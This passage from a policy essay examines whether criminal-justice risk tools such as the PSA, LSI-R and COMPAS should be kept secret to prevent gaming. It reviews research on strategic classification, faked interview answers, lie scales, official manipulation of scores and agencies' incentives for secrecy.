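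Even a defendant who knows every weight in the formula can't be sure that a lower score will help, because the judge is free to depart from it. This uncertainty also reduces the expected benefit of gaming the score.

People can also learn how a secret formula works. Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution" because the rule may leak and outsiders can often work it out from its results, though they accept that some settings may need it. In Germany, campaigners asked people to donate their data to help reverse-engineer the secret SCHUFA credit score. Defendants have no such campaign, but they can learn from cellmates, lawyers and their own earlier scores.

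### When hiding the rule backfires

In *Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning*, Akyol, Langbort and Başar (2016) measured the effect of openness by dividing the designer's loss when the algorithm is open by the loss when it is hidden. They assumed that openness is what allows people to be strategic. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) dropped that assumption in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*. In their model, people who can't see the rule study other people's results, guess the rule and respond to their guess.

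They define the "price of opacity" as the error rate when people respond to their guess minus the error rate when people respond to the real rule. A positive price means that secrecy makes decisions worse. They tested this on 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending site, using six features such as card use and length of credit history. The bank in their simulation used Hardt and colleagues' gaming-resistant rule, and each simulated applicant saw a limited number of earlier cases. When applicants had few cases to learn from, secrecy cost the bank about 9 percentage points of accuracy. With 4,096 cases each, it still cost about 4. (A correct decision here meant one that matched the site's own risk grade, whether or not the borrower repaid.)

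The applicants suffered too. When they had little to learn from, roughly half of those who deserved a loan and would have got one under an open rule were refused. Ghalme and colleagues also used the site's real social network to see what individual users could have learned from their contacts. One woman would have got her loan by reporting her true details, but nearly all her contacts had been refused, so she misjudged the rule, changed her details and was refused.

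These results assume that the bank has already raised its threshold because it expects everyone to game correctly. Qualified people then have to game to pass, and under secrecy many of them don't know how. That assumption doesn't hold in court, where developers of bail tools normally take the records as they are and don't raise the threshold. With such a tool, a low-risk defendant who does nothing gets the rating he deserves, and if secrecy stops a high-risk defendant from altering his record, the decision improves. Ghalme and colleagues acknowledge that the price of opacity can be negative, and they construct an example.

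They also prove that secrecy must increase errors if it changes the result for more than twice the share of people the open rule gets wrong. Each change either corrects an error or creates one, and secrecy can't correct more errors than the open rule made, so beyond that threshold most changes must be new errors. A very accurate rule meets this condition easily, but the PSA and similar tools are nowhere near that accurate. If an open rule misjudged 30% of people, secrecy would have to change the result for more than 60% of them before the guarantee applied. Below that level, the theorem doesn't settle whether secrecy helps or hurts.

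Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, also conclude that hiding the rule can lead to more mistakes. Their decision-maker judges people one after another and adjusts the rule after discovering mistakes. People can't see the current rule, so they respond to a weighted average of past ones, much as students look at last year's admission cut-offs. Compared with full openness, hiding the rule multiplies the worst-case number of mistakes by one of two factors, depending on the setting. One is the largest number of different true profiles that can all pass as the same profile. The other is 1/(1 − γ), where γ measures how long people remember past rules. If each rule counts 90% as much as the one that came after it, γ is 0.9 and the factor is 10.

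Hiding the rule does damage because someone who can't pass may change his features anyway, and the decision-maker then learns less from each case. If the rule were open, he would know the change was futile and leave his features alone.

Little of the proof applies to defendants. Shao and colleagues assume that some rule would judge everyone perfectly, which nobody believes of reoffending. They also assume that people know the past rules and that the rule keeps changing, whereas a county may keep the same formula for years. But futile changes do seem likely in court. In the invented county, 300 people have something they could alter, and under an open formula only 66 of them have a reason to. Under a secret formula, all 300 might try. The other 234 lies would change nobody's category, but they would end up in the records that developers use for the next version of the tool.

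### Results from hiring and shopping

Openness can also improve decisions by making a clue useless when decision-makers relied on it too readily. *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) shows this in a model of hiring. A firm wants talented applicants but can't observe talent. It can observe education, which raises productivity and which talented people acquire more easily. It also uses a feature that merely correlates with talent, such as wearing glasses, and that anyone can copy with almost no effort.

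In an example with invented numbers that fit the model, half of a firm's job applicants are talented, and 80% of the talented and 20% of the rest wear glasses. While the firm keeps its formula secret, it hires the applicants who wear glasses and gets 80% of its decisions right. Talented applicants don't get a degree, because it could only raise their chance of a job from 80% to 100%, and it costs more than a fifth of the pay. When the firm publishes its formula, everyone buys glasses, so glasses no longer indicate talent. Talented applicants now need a degree to stand out. If the degree costs the others more than the job pays, only the talented get one, and the firm gets every decision right.

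This improvement leaves the applicants worse off. The untalented lose the jobs that some of them used to get. The talented now all get jobs, but they need a degree that costs more than the extra chance of a job is worth. Wang and colleagues find that in most cases where the firm prefers openness the applicants prefer secrecy, and vice versa. But if the degree is moderately expensive and only slightly cheaper for talented people, everyone may get one and be hired, and both sides gain if education raises productivity enough.

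In criminal justice, the nearest equivalent to the degree is a programme that lowers risk. A prisoner who has years before a parole hearing could respond to an open formula as the talented applicants do, provided that low-risk prisoners find the programme easier to complete and that the prison has places. If there is a two-year waiting list, finishing the programme mostly shows who got a place. A defendant awaiting a bail hearing has no time to complete one. The model also assumes that applicants can't guess the hidden clue because there are so many possible clues, but a defendant hears the interview questions, which narrow the possibilities. A firm can also ignore what applicants go through to prove themselves, but a court can't ignore this when it makes low-risk people work for a release they already deserve.

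*AI in Action* (Waizmann 2025) makes the most direct defence of opacity among recent papers. It studies a firm that uses a learning algorithm to deal with a long series of customers, such as a retailer choosing between good in-house repairs and cheaper outsourced ones. The algorithm tries out actions and gradually favours the most profitable. Waizmann proves that the firm earns more if the algorithm is opaque, and that customers are often better off too, for example when it recommends products or sets the quality of a service. Customers who know less about the past attend more closely to what the firm is doing now, so the algorithm learns faster what works, and later customers benefit.

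"Opaque" here means that customers can't see the algorithm's inputs, which are its past dealings and the current conditions it observes. They do know how the algorithm learns, including its settings, because Waizmann makes these common knowledge. His result therefore doesn't support hiding a formula. At most it would support withholding case records, which agencies already do for privacy. The setting also differs from courts in that a bail tool doesn't experiment on defendants to find out which decisions are profitable, and a defendant can't go elsewhere.

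### Publishing part of the formula

In Cohen and colleagues' model, the decision-maker can release any true information that narrows down what the rule might be. It can give the weight of one feature, name the most important features, list the features the rule uses, or list some it doesn't use, as companies do when they announce that they ignore race or gender.

Releasing part of a rule can make its decisions much more accurate than releasing all of it. In one example, people's true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2, and only those at 1.9 or above are qualified. Raising a score takes effort equal to the distance moved, and passing is worth 1 unit of effort. The best rule to publish in full is a cut-off of 2. Everyone above 1 then finds it worthwhile to climb to 2, so unqualified people between 1 and 1.9 pass, and the rule is right only 55% of the time. Suppose instead that the cut-off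 is still 2, but people are told only that it is either 1.8 or 2, and they think 1.8 is nine times as likely. Unqualified people who raise their scores stop at 1.8 and fail. Qualified people are close enough to 2 that they go all the way to be safe, and pass. Accuracy rises to 100%.

This method works only because people are wrong about the cut-off in a helpful direction. The decision-maker also has to know what they believe. Cohen and colleagues assume that everyone starts with the same beliefs, but first-time and repeat defendants don't. If beliefs can take any form, working out the best thing to reveal is computationally intractable. A court that used this method would be relying on defendants to misunderstand the standard for their release, which would be hard to reconcile with a duty to treat them fairly.

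Cofone and Strandburg suggest a simpler compromise of publishing the list of items but keeping the weights secret. They point to banks and credit bureaus, which do roughly this, and argue that gaming is difficult for someone who doesn't know how the items combine, even in a simple weighted sum. That is plausible for a credit score with many inputs, where it is unclear whether opening another card would help or hurt.

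The argument for secrecy is much less convincing for a short tool that adds up points. Anyone who reads Marvin's five items can see which answers would help him. He can claim a job and deny using drugs without knowing that the job is worth two points and the drugs one. Withholding the weights protects the tool only when each answer is hard to change and a person has to choose which ones to change. It also keeps Marvin from knowing that lying only about drugs would be pointless.

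## Which items in real tools a person can manipulate

Marvin's tool is invented, so it can't show how much of a real score people can game. By Cofone and Strandburg's three tests for harmful gaming, the PSA contains almost nothing that a defendant can fake. The LSI-R and COMPAS contain a good deal that a person can fake, because many of their items depend on what that person tells an interviewer.

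### The Public Safety Assessment

Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research (APPR), which supports the PSA, lists nine items covering the person's age at arrest, the current charge, any pending charge, earlier convictions, missed court dates and earlier jail or prison sentences. Under APPR's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022), staff may use only administrative data and must ignore anything the person reports in an interview. If the state or national criminal history database is down, they aren't supposed to complete the assessment. Marvin's letter from the garage would be useless here because, as Stanford Law School notes, the PSA doesn't count employment. It also leaves out housing, mental health and drug use.

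A determined defendant can still try to manipulate a few items, including his date of birth. The PSA treats people under 23 as riskier, and some people have several birth dates on file. Staff normally use the date in the jail's system but replace it if other records clearly contradict it, for example if someone listed as 21 has adult arrests from ten years ago. A 22-year-old with no record might get away with adding a year to his age, though his clean record would already keep his score low.

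Defendants can also influence some items through plea bargaining. A charge doesn't count as a conviction if the defendant completes a diversion programme and the court dismisses it. Violent convictions count separately even when they arise from one incident, and three score worse than two. A lawyer who has read the manual therefore has a small extra reason to seek diversion or to get a third violent count dropped. But the lawyer needs a prosecutor or judge to agree, and would want these outcomes anyway. The police and prosecutors who choose the charges have far more influence over these items than the defendant does.

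Defendants can also see from the formula that missed court dates count heavily. A defendant who learns this and starts turning up to hearings lowers his actual risk along with his future score. But a tool built this way gives no credit for other kinds of improvement. Someone who has stopped drinking and found steady work since his last arrest gets the same score as someone who has done neither.

### The LSI-R

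*The Empirical Status of the Level of Service Inventory*, by Vose, Cullen and Smith, describes the LSI-R as 54 items in ten domains, which a trained officer scores after an interview of 45 minutes to an hour. Each item is worth one point. Some items are yes-or-no questions, and for the others the officer rates the person's situation from 0 (very unsatisfactory) to 3 (satisfactory), with a rating of 0 or 1 adding a point. Multi-Health Systems keeps its scoring keys confidential, but this description, in a journal that the federal courts publish, reveals how much each item counts and which ratings add a point.

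The table groups the domains by where an officer could get the evidence. The grouping is rough, because questions within a domain can differ.

| Main source of evidence | Domains (number of items) | Points | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official records | Criminal history (10) | 10 | 19% |
| Schools, employers, landlords or banks, if the officer asks them | Education and employment (10), accommodation (3), finances (2) | 15 | 28% |
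| The person's word, with some help from drug tests and treatment records | Alcohol and drugs (9), emotional and personal (5) | 14 | 26% |
| The person's word and the officer's impression | Companions (5), family (4), attitudes (4), leisure (2) | 15 | 28% |

Someone who should score all 15 points in the last row but avoided them by lying would drop at least one of the tool's five risk categories, though few people could do that. More realistically, a prisoner who has learned to sound remorseful would avoid only the four points for attitudes. The moderate category runs from 24 to 33, so he would move down a category if his true score were between 24 and 27, but not if it were between 28 and 33.

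He also has to persuade an interviewer, which is harder than ticking a box. Officers complete the LSI-R from the person's file as well as the interview (*The Level of Service Inventory–Revised Profile of English Prisoners*, 2006), so they may not believe a claim that contradicts the file.

Tools seem to be least consistent in measuring the items that are easiest to fake. The *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* reports a 2010 study in which Farabee and colleagues compared matching LSI-R and COMPAS scales in California's prison system. The two criminal history scales correlated at 0.64 and the two drug scales at 0.53, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The two attitude scales correlated at only 0.20. Northpointe attributes the weak correlations to the scales covering different aspects of the same subject, which may be partly right. But if two established tools barely agree on who has criminal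 attitudes, their attitude scores contain less accurate information for gaming to distort.

### COMPAS

COMPAS is somewhere between the other two, but it is hard to say where because its weights are secret. Its two main risk scores combine the person's current age and age at first arrest with several subscales. The table's question counts come from *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018), and the sources of the answers are based on the wording in Northpointe's *Measurement & Treatment Implications of COMPAS Core Scales* (2009).

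| Subscale | Questions | Source of the answers | Risk score that uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal involvement | 4 | Records | General |
| History of violence | 9 | Records | Violent |
| History of non-compliance | 5 | Records | Violent |
| Vocational and educational problems | 12 | The person | Both |
| Substance abuse | 10 | The person (9), current charges (1) | General |

Records therefore supply the answers to 14 of the 26 questions behind the violence score, but only 5 of the 26 behind the general score. Many of the other questions concern the past, such as the person's usual grades in high school or whether he used hard drugs as a juvenile. These items are static, but he can easily misreport them, and few probation officers are likely to request a school transcript to check his grades.

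The number of questions doesn't show how much they affect the score. When Rudin and colleagues tried to reconstruct part of the formula from records in Broward County, Florida, they found that age counted heavily. By their estimate, a 30-year-old's general score is 0.56 lower than that of an otherwise identical 20-year-old. In Northpointe's combined reference group, each decile from the fifth to the ninth spans 0.2, so the age difference alone amounts to nearly three deciles in that range. Only the company could confirm this estimate. If it is roughly right, much of what the secret weights conceal is the effect of age, which no defendant can manipulate.

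Some of the questions that look easiest to fake don't count toward either score. The criminal thinking scale includes statements for the person to accept or reject, such as "A hungry person has a right to steal." Northpointe uses these questions, like most of the questionnaire's 137, to plan supervision and treatment. A defendant who doesn't know this may lie on all of them, which misleads the officer who chooses his programmes without lowering his risk score. Telling him which questions count would remove his reason to lie on the others, but it would also show him which lies could lower his score.

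Secrecy does help prevent gaming when the scoring of a question isn't obvious. One item on the substance abuse scale is whether the person thinks he would benefit from drug treatment. He may say yes because he assumes that willingness looks good, while the scale presumably counts it as a sign of a drug problem. If the scoring were public, people who need treatment would have a reason to deny it. Secrecy avoids this problem, but people who answer candidly get higher scores, even though the same questionnaire should be steering them into treatment.

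Northpointe has come to rely less on interviews for one type of score. Its 2009 scale for failure to appear had 18 items, 11 of which were interview questions about matters such as family contact, housing and aliases. Its later pretrial scale needs an interview for only two items.

### Catching false answers

The easiest check is the official record, which settles most questions about arrests, convictions and missed hearings. For jobs and addresses, an officer can interview someone else who knows the person, such as an employer, landlord or partner. This is called a collateral interview, and it works less well when the other person goes along with the lie, as Marvin's cousin does. The COMPAS questionnaire also covers whether the person can verify his employer and give a verifiable address.

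Neither method helps much with feelings and opinions, so COMPAS has two hidden checks. The *Practitioners Guide* explains that the Lie Scale uses questions about feeling unhappy or angry. Hardly anyone can truthfully answer "never", so a pattern of such answers alerts the officer that the person may be lying or careless. The Random Responding test uses 37 pairs of questions whose answers usually go together. Northpointe set its threshold to flag the 5% of respondents who look most likely to be answering at random, so the test will flag about one person in 20 in a similar group even if nobody in it answered at random. Northpointe calls the test's true positive rate reliable but gives no figure for it.

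A lie scale flags people who deny even common faults, so someone who has read the manual can admit to feeling angry now and then and lie on the other questions.

### Do offenders' answers still predict reoffending?

Most research on faking concerns questionnaires that people fill in themselves, where lying should be easiest. *Predictive Validity Despite Social Desirability* (Mills, Loza and Kroner, 2003) studied 124 men in Canadian federal prisons who were being psychologically assessed for release decisions. The men completed the Self-Appraisal Questionnaire, 72 true-or-false items that Loza had developed to predict reoffending, and a 40-item test of the tendency to give flattering answers. The researchers compared the questionnaire answers with criminal records. Some men shaded their answers, but the questionnaire still predicted reoffending, because differences in risk affected the scores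 more than differences in the urge to look good.

Kroner, Mills and Morgan (2006), in *Socially Desirable Responding and the Measurement of Violent and Criminal Risk*, reached the same conclusion with 76 men serving sentences of two to six years. Both samples are small, and the men in the 2003 study were volunteers. Their answers to the research questionnaire may not have affected their release, so they may have had less reason to lie than they would to a parole board.

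Flattering answers may do so little damage because the people who give them are somewhat less dangerous. *An Investigation Into the Relationship Between Socially Desirable Responding and Offender Self-Report* (Mills and Kroner, 2005) describes earlier research on offenders who scored high on impression management, the deliberate effort to look good. These offenders reported fewer antisocial attitudes and less antisocial history than others, and objective assessments also rated them as lower risk. Someone who cares what officials think of him may be easier to keep out of trouble. If so, treating every flattering answer as a lie would throw away useful information.

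The largest body of evidence suggests a small effect. Hildebrand, Wibbelink and Verschuere (2018), in *Do impression management and self-deception distort self-report measures*, pooled published studies of offenders' answers about risk factors that can change, such as attitudes. People who scored higher on impression management reported slightly fewer of these risk factors, with an average correlation of −0.158 across 157 results. For self-deception, which means sincerely believing an over-favourable account of oneself, the correlation was −0.120 across 170 results. Impression management accounted for about 2.5% of the variation in the answers (the square of −0.158). These correlations don't measure lying directly, since some people who scored higher may have had less to report, and a skilled liar may also lie on the impression management test.

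These studies mostly measured how people answer of their own accord. Kelsey, Rogers and Robinson instead tested whether jail detainees with moderate or high levels of psychopathy could make themselves look good on three self-report psychopathy questionnaires. When they tried, the detainees' average scores were lower than those of college students and the general public. This supports Bambauer and Zarsky's worry about psychopathy tests in parole hearings, at least when the test is a questionnaire. In the standard psychopathy assessment, the PCL-R, a trained assessor rates the person from an interview and a file. The detainees' success also counts against secrecy as a remedy, because many statements on self-report questionnaires make it fairly plain which answer looks healthy, even without the scoring key.

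*Disconfirmation of the Predictive Validity of the Self-Appraisal Questionnaire* (2006) found that this questionnaire's predictions also didn't hold up in a sample of high-risk drug offenders. The offenders may have lied, or the questionnaire may have asked about the wrong things for this group.

Evidence from tools in everyday use is more reassuring, since those answers have consequences. The *Practitioners Guide* reports on 6,485 California prisoners about to be released on parole. Each one-decile rise on the vocational and educational scale was associated with an 11% higher rate of return to prison for breaking parole rules, the largest effect among the 11 needs scales in the analysis. Most of the answers on that scale were informative even though they came from the prisoners themselves. However, Northpointe had an interest in this result, and returns for breaking parole rules depend partly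 on how closely parole officers watch someone.

In *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues cite several studies of people whom officers assessed more than once with the LSI-R or the Post-Conviction Risk Assessment, a federal probation tool. People whose scores fell between assessments were less likely to be arrested again afterwards, and people whose scores rose were more likely to be. If most of the drops in score had come from better lying, they wouldn't have predicted fewer arrests. Some people may still have lowered their scores by lying, but on average a lower score reflected real improvement.

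### Accuracy after publication

None of this research shows whether a tool's predictions got worse once its items and weights became public, and no published study appears to have tested that directly. The PSA would be a good test case, because the Laura and John Arnold Foundation published its full formula in 2016, when some courts were already using it. DeMichele, Baumgartner and colleagues (2020) assessed its predictions in Kentucky, including whether they worked equally well for different races, and Brittain, Georges and Martin (2021) published another validation, *Examining the Predictive Validity of the Public Safety Assessment*. Neither study set out to compare the tool's accuracy before and after its formula was published. Even from a clean comparison, we would learn little about interview-based tools, because defendants can do almost nothing to manipulate the PSA's items.

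An interview-based tool whose scoring rules had become public would be a better test. Idaho's annotated LSI-R scoresheet and scoring guide have been public since EPIC obtained them in 2019, and a researcher could compare how well Idaho's scores predicted reoffending before and after that. But the comparison would be weak unless a fair number of prisoners had read the documents.

Repeated assessments give some indirect evidence about manipulation, because someone who has already sat through the LSI-R interview knows what the officer will ask. Among the studies that Vose and colleagues list, a 1998 study by Kirkpatrick correlated scores at four points in time with outcomes after release. The correlation was 0.27 for 138 people at intake, 0.40 for 88 people at three months, 0.29 for 31 at nine months and 0.60 for 17 at a year. In a study by O'Keefe and colleagues from the same year, the correlation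 fell from 0.31 at parolees' first assessment to 0.22 at their second. The correlations do not decline consistently, though the later groups in Kirkpatrick's study are too small to prove much.

The LSI has also kept working despite long use. About 900 correctional agencies in North America were using some version of it when Vose and colleagues reviewed 47 studies from 1982 to 2008. Higher scores went with more reoffending in 97.9% of the studies, and about four-fifths found a statistically significant relationship. By then large numbers of prisoners and probationers had been interviewed, and some had presumably told others about it. But counting significant results doesn't show how strong the predictions were, so a gradual decline could have gone unnoticed.

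### Keeping the questions confidential

Psychologists keep some tests secret for a related reason, which they call test security. A memory test measures very little if the person taking it has rehearsed the answers, so publishers restrict who can buy such tests and ask buyers not to circulate the questions. Multi-Health Systems applies the same practice to its risk tools. Its page for the *LSI-R:SV*, an eight-item screening version of the LSI-R, lists a qualification level that buyers must meet.

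Test security is a good reason to keep the details of a lie scale secret, because the scale stops working once people know how it detects lying. It is also some reason to conceal questions about attitudes and personality, since a coach could supply better answers, and to conceal the full scoring guide for the LSI-R. Officers repeat the LSI-R interview to track progress, so a person who had the guide could prepare for the next one, although the first interview will already have shown him the questions. The argument doesn't apply to the PSA, which has no interview to rehearse for, or to the criminal history items in the other tools.

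Test security is a poor rationale for keeping parts of COMPAS secret, because the material it would protect is already public. Northpointe's 2009 guide, available on Michigan's state website, lists the questions for each scale, and the company's 2012 manual explains how the Lie Scale works. A publisher worried about coaching would protect the questions first, since a coach needs them more than the weights. Publishing the questions but keeping the weights secret makes more sense as a way to stop competitors from copying the formula.

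## Manipulation by officials, and secrecy that serves agencies and vendors

Hiding a risk tool's weights from defendants does not stop an official who wants a particular result. The argument that secrecy prevents gaming rests on the assumption that the people who cheat are the people being scored, but an officer decides what goes into the file and usually knows more about the formula than the public does. Officers score the LSI-R themselves, the PSA's manual is public, and equivant says every agency using COMPAS has full access to its scoring.

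### Colombia's poverty score

The clearest evidence of officials manipulating a score comes from a welfare programme. In 1994 Colombia began a Census of the Poor, which gave each family a score from 0 (poorest) to 100 based on its housing, utilities, education and household members. Urban families scoring 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance. The central government wrote the questionnaire and the scoring software, but each municipality conducted the interviews and processed the answers.

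Camacho and Conover's *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (2010) examined the records of about 18 million people in urban areas. Municipal officials received the formula some time after July 1997, in a presentation and a pamphlet. Before 1998, Camacho and Conover found no reliable jump in the number of people at the cut-off score of 47. From 1998, far more people scored just below the cut-off than just above it, and the gap grew over the following years.

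Most of the scores matched when recalculated from the recorded answers. Most of the cheating was in the answers, so an auditor who checked only the arithmetic would have found little wrong. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day and gave all of them a score of 31. They came from different neighbourhoods but had the same answers on schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same supervisor, coordinator and data entry clerk. Across the country, about 415,000 people had suspiciously similar answers. Of these, 97% scored below 47, compared with about half of people in a 1993 national survey.

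By a rough estimate, three million of the country's 40 million people had false scores, at a cost of around 7% of the health and social security budget. Camacho and Conover think the motive was mainly votes. The jump at 47 was larger where the previous election for mayor had been close, but only in the six months before an election. It was somewhat smaller in places with more community organisations and newspaper readers, though this evidence is weaker. A recession in 1999 doesn't explain the jump, because household surveys from 1997 and 2003 showed no such jump.

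This is also the best real-world evidence that disclosing a formula can ruin a score, and it supports the case for secrecy. Colombia's government drew the same lesson, so for its second census, which began in 2003, it wrote a new questionnaire and kept the formula secret. Secrecy may have stopped some of the cheating by officials, but Camacho and Conover cite a 2008 study by Bottia, Cardona and Medina that documents manipulation by individuals in the second census.

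Some of this carries over to criminal justice, where bail and parole tools also have cut-offs with large consequences and local staff also enter the facts. The motive is different, because a probation officer wins no votes by lowering scores. An officer might lower a score to reduce the supervision a client needs, or raise one for fear of blame if the client reoffends. Unlike the Colombian families, who had no reason to complain about wrongly low scores, a defendant with a wrongly high score has good reason to complain. He can therefore act as a check on officials, but only if he can see what they entered.

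### Drug weights in federal sentencing

Drug quantities recorded in US federal cases are a closer example, although they involve a legal threshold rather than a risk score. A drug-trafficking conviction carries a minimum sentence of ten years once the quantity reaches a set weight. In 2010 Congress raised that weight for crack cocaine from 50 grams to 280 grams. Tuttle (2025), in *Racial Disparities in Federal Sentencing*, compared about 41,000 crack cases under the old threshold with about 9,000 under the new one. The share of cases recorded at 280 to 290 grams rose from 0.5% to 3.8%.

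The cluster at 280 grams appeared in prosecutors' case files but not in records of drug seizures, which suggests that it did not come from dealers changing how much they carried or police changing how they investigated. About 30% of prosecutors accounted for it. Prosecutors can influence the drug quantity in a case because it need not match what police seized. They can rely on an informant's testimony, or hold one person responsible for everything a group sold.

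A prosecutor might have an innocent reason to record 280 grams for someone who sold far more, since 280 is enough to trigger the minimum. If that explained the new cluster at 280 grams, it should consist mainly of cases that prosecutors would once have recorded at just over 50 grams. But the share of cases at 50 to 60 grams fell by only half a percentage point. Tuttle estimates, with a wide margin of error, that about 80% of the increase at 280 grams came from the whole range between 50 and 280 grams.

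The increase was 1.4 percentage points for white defendants and 3.4 for Black and Hispanic defendants. Before 2010, the recorded quantities between 60 and 280 grams were nearly identical across these groups, so differences in how much people sold are unlikely to explain the gap. The gap was larger in states where people searched more often for a racial slur on Google, but this correlation between states can't establish any individual prosecutor's motives.

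Nobody could have prevented this by hiding the threshold, which is in a statute. Stricter proof did seem to help. In June 2013, in *Alleyne v. United States*, the Supreme Court raised the standard of proof for facts that trigger a mandatory minimum and gave juries the job of deciding them when a case goes to trial. In prosecutors' files, the share of cases at 280 to 290 grams fell from 9.1% in 2011–2013 to 6.8% in 2014–2016. (These shares are higher than those in the sentencing data, probably because many of the files record no weight.)

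Manipulation may well be rarer in risk assessment than in prosecution, because probation officers are supposed to be neutral, whereas a prosecutor's job is to win cases. But officers don't have to prove their answers about a defendant's attitudes to a jury.

### Changing answers and overriding scores

An official who disagrees with a risk score can override it or change an answer. An override leaves a record if staff write down the reason, as Northpointe asks them to, but a changed answer leaves no such record. On the LSI-R, rating a prisoner 1 instead of 2 on a single item adds a point, which is enough to move someone from 23 points to 24, where the moderate category begins. An agency that discourages overrides may therefore get more changed answers.

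The officer may have good intentions, or may know something the form doesn't ask about. But the person being scored bears the consequences of any mistake. Suppose Marvin has a real part-time job and payslips to prove it, but the officer distrusts him and records him as unemployed. His score stays at ten when it should be eight, and the judge sees "high". If the county withholds his completed form, as Kentucky did with Donald Lynch's, he cannot find out about the error.

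An agency can look for this kind of manipulation in its own records. Suppose that in Marvin's county, where high risk starts at nine points, 60 people score seven, 80 score eight, 25 score nine and 45 score ten. A steady decline from 60 to 45 would put 55 people at eight and 50 at nine, so officers may have moved about 25 people below the cut-off.

The gap could also arise without manipulation, because the weights make some totals more common than others. Camacho and Conover ruled this out in Colombia by plotting the scores from about 16 billion possible combinations of answers, which they could do only because they had the formula. Tuttle used the years before 2010 for comparison, when 280 grams had no special meaning. A county that had moved its cut-off could make a similar before-and-after comparison without knowing the weights.

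Even a genuine cluster doesn't show who caused it. In the country of Georgia, McConnell and Millán-Quijano (2024) found a cluster at the cut-off for a welfare benefit and attributed it to the households. A county could check whether its cluster was concentrated among a few officers, as a similar one was among a minority of federal prosecutors. If a third of the officers accounted for nearly all of it, defendants' lies would be an unlikely cause.

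### Whose interests secrecy serves

Agencies and vendors can also benefit from secrecy without changing anyone's score. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) build on their earlier work on gaming by examining the people who claim that secrecy prevents it. A principal-agent problem arises when one party acts for another but has its own interests and knows more about what it is doing. A homeowner who can't see the roof has this problem with a roofer. In their account, the public has the same problem with agencies and vendors.

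An agency may spend too little on accuracy because outsiders can't tell how much better the tool could be. It may also concentrate on the mistakes that attract blame. A released defendant who commits a crime makes the news, while one whom a judge jails needlessly goes unnoticed. Cofone and Strandburg see the same incentive in PredPol, a policing program whose crime predictions were wrong more than 99% of the time. Police departments complain when it misses a crime, and the people it wrongly flags have no say. (Crime at any one place and time is rare, so even a careful forecast would usually be wrong.)

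Once an agency is using a tool, disclosing how it works exposes the agency to lawsuits and criticism, while most of the benefit goes to defendants and the public. The agency therefore has a reason to overstate the danger of gaming, though its staff may sincerely believe what they say.

Vendors also want secrecy to keep competitors out. Cofone and Strandburg accept that a company may need some secrecy to recover its investment, but they consider this a weak reason when a government pays for a custom-built tool, because the price already covers the work. Secrecy can also reward poor work, since a county can't easily judge the quality of a risk-assessment tool even after years of use.

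One of their examples is New York City's school admissions lottery, which uses priority rules and random numbers. Officials have kept the process secret from parents, citing trade secrecy and fear of gaming. Parents might take advantage of a priority rule, but they can't change a random number. In *Inner Workings*, a 2020 NYU Law profile, Strandburg recalled a feeling that people sometimes used gaming as "an excuse so that we don't have to debate" trade secrecy.

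Having a motive to exaggerate doesn't make a claim false. A vendor would have the same interests and give the same warnings if people really could game its tool. Defence lawyers and rival companies have interests of their own in openness. The motive to exaggerate is a good reason to check what agencies say about gaming, but finding out what a defendant could fake still requires examining the tool item by item.

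### Error profiles and the burden of proof

Cofone and Strandburg would begin the check with a tool's error profile, or how often the tool makes each kind of mistake, overall and for each social group. A risk-assessment tool can rate someone as high risk who would have stayed out of trouble, or rate someone as low risk who then gets into trouble. In this invented example, a tool scores 500 people in each of two groups, and everyone's later conduct is known.

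| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high, would not have failed | 30 of 350 (9%) | 70 of 350 (20%) |
| Rated low, failed | 70 of 150 (47%) | 30 of 150 (20%) |
| **All mistakes** | **100 of 500 (20%)** | **100 of 500 (20%)** |

The tool is equally accurate for both groups, but harmless people in Group B are more than twice as likely as those in Group A to get a high rating. Critics of COMPAS have made a similar complaint about how it treats Black defendants.

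Publishing these figures doesn't help anyone game the tool or copy it, so Cofone and Strandburg would make them public for every tool that makes important decisions. Large gaps between groups would create a rebuttable presumption that the agency should disclose more, as would a heavy tilt towards one kind of mistake, unless the public had a good reason to prefer that tilt. The agency would then have to justify the pattern or open up more of the tool, perhaps only to auditors or a court.

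The presumption is rebuttable because a gap can have causes other than bias or neglect. In child welfare, agencies hold more data on poor families, so a tool can flag them too often even if no one intends it. In criminal justice, the cause may also be mathematical. If one group is rearrested or misses court more often than another, a tool whose scores mean the same thing for both groups will usually still make different kinds of mistakes about them. Almost every risk-assessment tool would therefore trigger the presumption, and much would depend on which explanations a regulator accepted.

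The error profile also helps test whether an agency's alarm about gaming is credible. Successful gaming increases the number of people the tool wrongly rates low risk. If the agency already tolerates many such errors, its alarm is hard to take seriously. But a county can change the balance of errors by moving its cut-off, without altering the formula. A lopsided profile may therefore reflect the county's caution about releasing people, which publishing the vendor's weights would not correct.

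Cofone and Strandburg think the fear of gaming is a weak reason for secrecy when a tool is either very accurate or very inaccurate. A very accurate tool is usually hard to game, and a very inaccurate one makes so many mistakes that gaming hardly matters. By contrast, they think a company's claim to trade secrecy is strongest when its tool is very accurate. They find tools of middling accuracy the hardest to judge and concede that sometimes "a secret, gameable proxy is the social optimum". Most risk-assessment tools probably belong in this middle group. The PSA, for example, sorts people into groups with very different failure rates but still makes many mistakes about individuals. Cofone and Strandburg's framework doesn't settle the question for bail and parole, but it puts the burden of explanation on the agency.

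### Calculating the profile without the formula

An evaluator can work out an error profile before the agency publishes its formula, so the proposal is not circular. The evaluator needs only each person's rating, what the person did afterwards and which group the person belongs to. An agency has the ratings and can get the rest from court and arrest records.

Detention is a harder problem, because nobody knows what a jailed person would have done if released. Suppose judges jail 60 of the 70 people in Group B whom the tool wrongly rated high. The other ten are released and stay out of trouble, so the records show only ten mistakes among 290 harmless people, and the error rate appears to be about 3% when it is 20%. The more closely judges follow the tool, the fewer of its harshest mistakes anyone can detect. An evaluator could study the high-rated people whom judges release, but those are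 presumably the ones who looked safest.

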